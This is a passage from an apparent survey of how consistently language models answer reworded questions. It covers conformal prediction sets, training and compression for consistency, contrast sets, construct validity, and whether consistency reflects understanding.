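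### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

A score that predicts correctness still gives no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by returning a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. Xin and colleagues adapted it to reworded multiple-choice questions. The basic method has three steps:

1. Give each option a score for how implausible the model finds it, such as 1 minus its probability.
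2. Collect the scores of the correct options on calibration questions, whose answers are known, and choose a threshold. With 999 questions and a target of 90%, it is the 900th lowest score.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct answer. This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the questions does not affect the probabilities. The guarantee is an average over questions, so coverage could be 99% on easy ones and 60% on hard ones. Sets can also reach 90% coverage by including most of the options.

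Rewording every question in the same way keeps the scores exchangeable, but rewording only the new ones, as happens when users choose their own words, can break this. Xin and colleagues average each option's score over several paraphrases of the question. The guarantee then carries over if paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of rewordings as paraphrasing the original, because the averages also have the same distribution. Small shifts in meaning are likely to break this condition.

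They tested this case with Qwen3-8B on five datasets. Each question had six options, and the target was 90%. Some versions used the model's own probabilities, and others used a small classifier trained to predict the correct option from the model's internal activity.

| Source of the scores | Coverage | Average options in the set | Options added or removed by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities, one wording | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
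| Model's probabilities, average of six wordings | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, one wording | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Classifier trained with paraphrases, one wording | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Same classifier, average of six wordings | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Xin and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of the reduction from 2.89 options to 1.33 comes from the classifier. Averaging over paraphrases mainly makes the sets more stable, and it does so only when the classifier supplies the scores.

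The second row casts doubt on the assumption. If it held, averaging the model's own probabilities would also give at least 90% coverage, apart from random error, but coverage was only 86.1%. The paraphrases of reworded questions probably differed from the paraphrases of the originals. In the experiment, the classifier's coverage was still close to the target, but the theory does not guarantee this for these paraphrases.

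### Training for consistency

If consistent answers are more often right, developers might train models to be consistent. Choi fine-tuned three small models on examples that told them to restate the question, write a paraphrase of it and check that the same option still fitted. The table gives the results before and after training. The deviation is the average standard deviation used to calculate XParaCon, so a lower value means greater consistency.

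| Model and type of question | Accuracy | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.220 → 0.162 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.158 → 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.139 → 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 0.045 → 0.035 |

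On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but lost five points of accuracy, while Mistral gained six points and became slightly less consistent. Choi mentions the possible trade-off for Llama but not Mistral's lower consistency.

Llama's gains are probably overstated. Choi kept only questions on which Llama was inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on them. The other two models are a fairer test, and they improved less.

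Flouro and Chadwick claim that compression can have a similar effect. Their method removes parameters in stages and, after each stage, trains the smaller model to match the original's probabilities. They argue that a large network has many redundant pathways, so a rewording can activate a different one and change the answer. With 32% of its parameters removed, Qwen3-0.6B's agreement with itself rose from 23.8% to 55.9%. Agreement was 46.4% with 46% removed and 51.4% with 62% removed.

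They don't identify the prompts behind these figures, which don't match their results on two named sets of 50 questions. On those sets, the same 32% reduction raised Semantic Stability from 0.296 to 0.316 for mathematics but nearly halved it for facts, so the average fell from 0.368 to 0.274. They also don't report accuracy at the different levels of compression, so the rise to 55.9% could include wrong answers that the model had begun to repeat, as it did when it called the sun the largest planet. Even without these problems, results from one very small model would be weak evidence about larger ones.

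An invented example shows how training for consistency can go wrong. A model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and, on the other 40, picks at random between the right city and a wrong one each time the wording changes. Here are three ways to make it perfectly consistent:

| | Agreement across wordings | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
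| Always gives the wrong city on the 40 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Declines the 40 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Declines everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A training method that rewards only agreement rewards these outcomes equally. Declining the 40 questions could be an improvement because the model no longer invents answers, but its accuracy falls as much as if it always gave the wrong city. Anyone who trains for consistency should therefore report right, wrong and declined answers separately.

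### Edits that change the meaning

Counting refusals and errors requires an answer key. Another safeguard is to add questions whose answers should differ. Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in 2020, in which experts make small edits to questions so that the answers change. Thomas and Thomas used the idea in 2026 when they wrote false versions of their theorems.

Suppose we ask a model three questions:

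- Original: What is the capital of Australia?
- Paraphrase: Which city is Australia's capital?
- Edit: What is the largest city of Australia?

The right answers are Canberra, Canberra and Sydney. A model can do any of the following:

| | Answer changes after the edit | Answer stays the same after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer to the paraphrase** | Canberra, Canberra, Sydney: it responds to the meaning | Canberra, Canberra, Canberra: it misses the change |
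| **Different answer to the paraphrase** | Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney: it responds to any change of wording | Canberra, Melbourne, Canberra: it responds only to the harmless change |

A paraphrase test alone can't separate the two models in the top row, and a test with edits alone can't separate the two in the left column. Over many questions, we can combine the tests by calculating

share of edits that change the answer − share of paraphrases that change the answer.

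A model that changes its answer after 90% of edits and 10% of paraphrases scores 0.8. A model that always says Sydney scores 0. A model that guesses at random among four options also scores 0 on average, because it changes its answer 75% of the time after both edits and paraphrases. This score still ignores correctness, so a model that wrongly answered the edited question with Perth would get full credit. If the answers are known, a better method is that of Gardner and colleagues, who count a set only when the model gets every question in it right.

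The edits need as much checking as the paraphrases. They should also change no more words than the paraphrases do, or a model that reacts to the amount of new wording could pass the test. "Did the dog bite the man?" and "Did the man bite the dog?" use the same words, so the pair is a good test of whether the model responds to the meaning.

### What a consistency score measures

A score has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics benchmarks to explain two kinds of evidence for this. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, they should rank models in roughly the same way (convergent evidence) and correlate less with tests of other abilities than with each other (discriminant evidence). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies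 both ideas to 56 benchmarks.

Evidence that consistency scores agree with other measures of consistency (convergent evidence) is mixed. PromptSensiScore correlates strongly with a limit derived from next-token probabilities, but POSIX can rank a model that changes its answer as more consistent than one that doesn't. Evidence that the scores measure something other than accuracy (discriminant evidence) is weaker. The Invariance Gap is almost a restatement of accuracy, and how often models changed their answers when the options were reordered closely tracked their accuracy on other questions.

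The better a consistency score predicts correct answers, the more useful it is when there is no answer key. When there is one, though, the score may have less discriminant validity, meaning that it adds less information beyond accuracy. It is still useful if it predicts something that accuracy doesn't. To test this, researchers could take models with the same accuracy, measure their consistency on half of the rewordings, and check whether it predicts changed answers on the other half. If it doesn't, they could report accuracy alone.

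Psychologists check both kinds of evidence together with a multitrait-multimethod matrix. They measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations. Applied to consistency and accuracy, each measured with multiple-choice and free-text questions over a group of models, the method might give either of these invented results:

| Correlation of consistency in multiple choice with | Valid score | Doubtful score |
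|---|---|---|
| consistency in free text | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| accuracy in multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| accuracy in free text | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In the middle column, consistency in one format correlates with consistency in the other. In the last column, consistency correlates mostly with accuracy in the same format, so the consistency score may reflect how well a model handles multiple-choice questions.

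Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a version for language models. They turn each output into a point in a space and measure how far the point moves when the prompt changes. The observed movement has three parts:

movement = trait + method + random error.

They measure the trait of instability in five ways, by varying the wording, the role the model plays, the length of the conversation, the language and the way the model reasons. If a model's outputs change a lot under translation but little under paraphrase, they attribute the change to translation as a method. If the outputs change a lot under every variation, they count the instability as a trait of the model.

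This is a sensible reason to report paraphrase consistency and cross-lingual consistency separately. But a model that learned little Hindi is less reliable in Hindi, so treating the difference as a side effect of the method could hide a fault that matters to users. Their table also assigns each type of change to only one trait, while a full matrix needs different traits measured by the same method, as in the comparison of consistency with accuracy above. Without that, nobody can tell how much of a score comes from the method.

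Sakhawat and colleagues require that a small change in an output move its point only a little. They therefore exclude arithmetic, formal logic and computer code, because changing a plus sign to a minus sign barely alters the text but completely alters the result. Many factual answers have the same problem, since 1942 and 1943 also differ by only one character. Their geometry suits questions about political views better than the mathematical and factual questions that most tests of semantic reliability use. For those questions, researchers can build the matrix from ordinary scores.

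### Understanding or regular behaviour

Many of these researchers interpret consistency as a sign of understanding. Choi thinks inconsistent answers suggest that models rely on surface patterns instead of meaning. Wu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from questions that models answer correctly but unstably, although they warn that a consistent model can still be wrong. Ohmer and colleagues used agreement across a model's own translations to test whether the model separates meaning from form.

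A simple program can answer paraphrases consistently without understanding anything. For example, it could pick out the country's name in any question about capitals and look up the answer in a table. It would give the same answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?", and with a second table it could handle the edit about the largest city. It would fail if asked which city would be the capital if Australia moved its government to Perth. Each new kind of question rules out some simple programs, so passing varied tests is better evidence of understanding than passing many paraphrases of the same kind.

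Inconsistency doesn't prove a lack of understanding. People also answer differently when a survey question is reworded, and we don't conclude that they can't understand the language. A model may represent a question correctly and still make an error when producing the answer. A consistency test doesn't identify why a model is inconsistent, but an inconsistent model is less reliable regardless.

Some of the disagreement is about what understanding is. If it consists of abilities such as recognising a paraphrase, noticing a changed detail and drawing conclusions, then better tests can measure more of it. The philosopher John Searle rejected this view in 1980, arguing that correct replies don't show understanding. He imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language. If Searle is right, no consistency score can show whether a model understands.

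Examining a model's internals can answer narrower questions, such as whether its matching answers in two languages come from one shared representation. Ifergan and colleagues edited BLOOM and found evidence that they often don't. A model can be semantically reliable without a shared representation, so a test with both paraphrases and changes of meaning can measure semantic reliability without settling whether the model understands.
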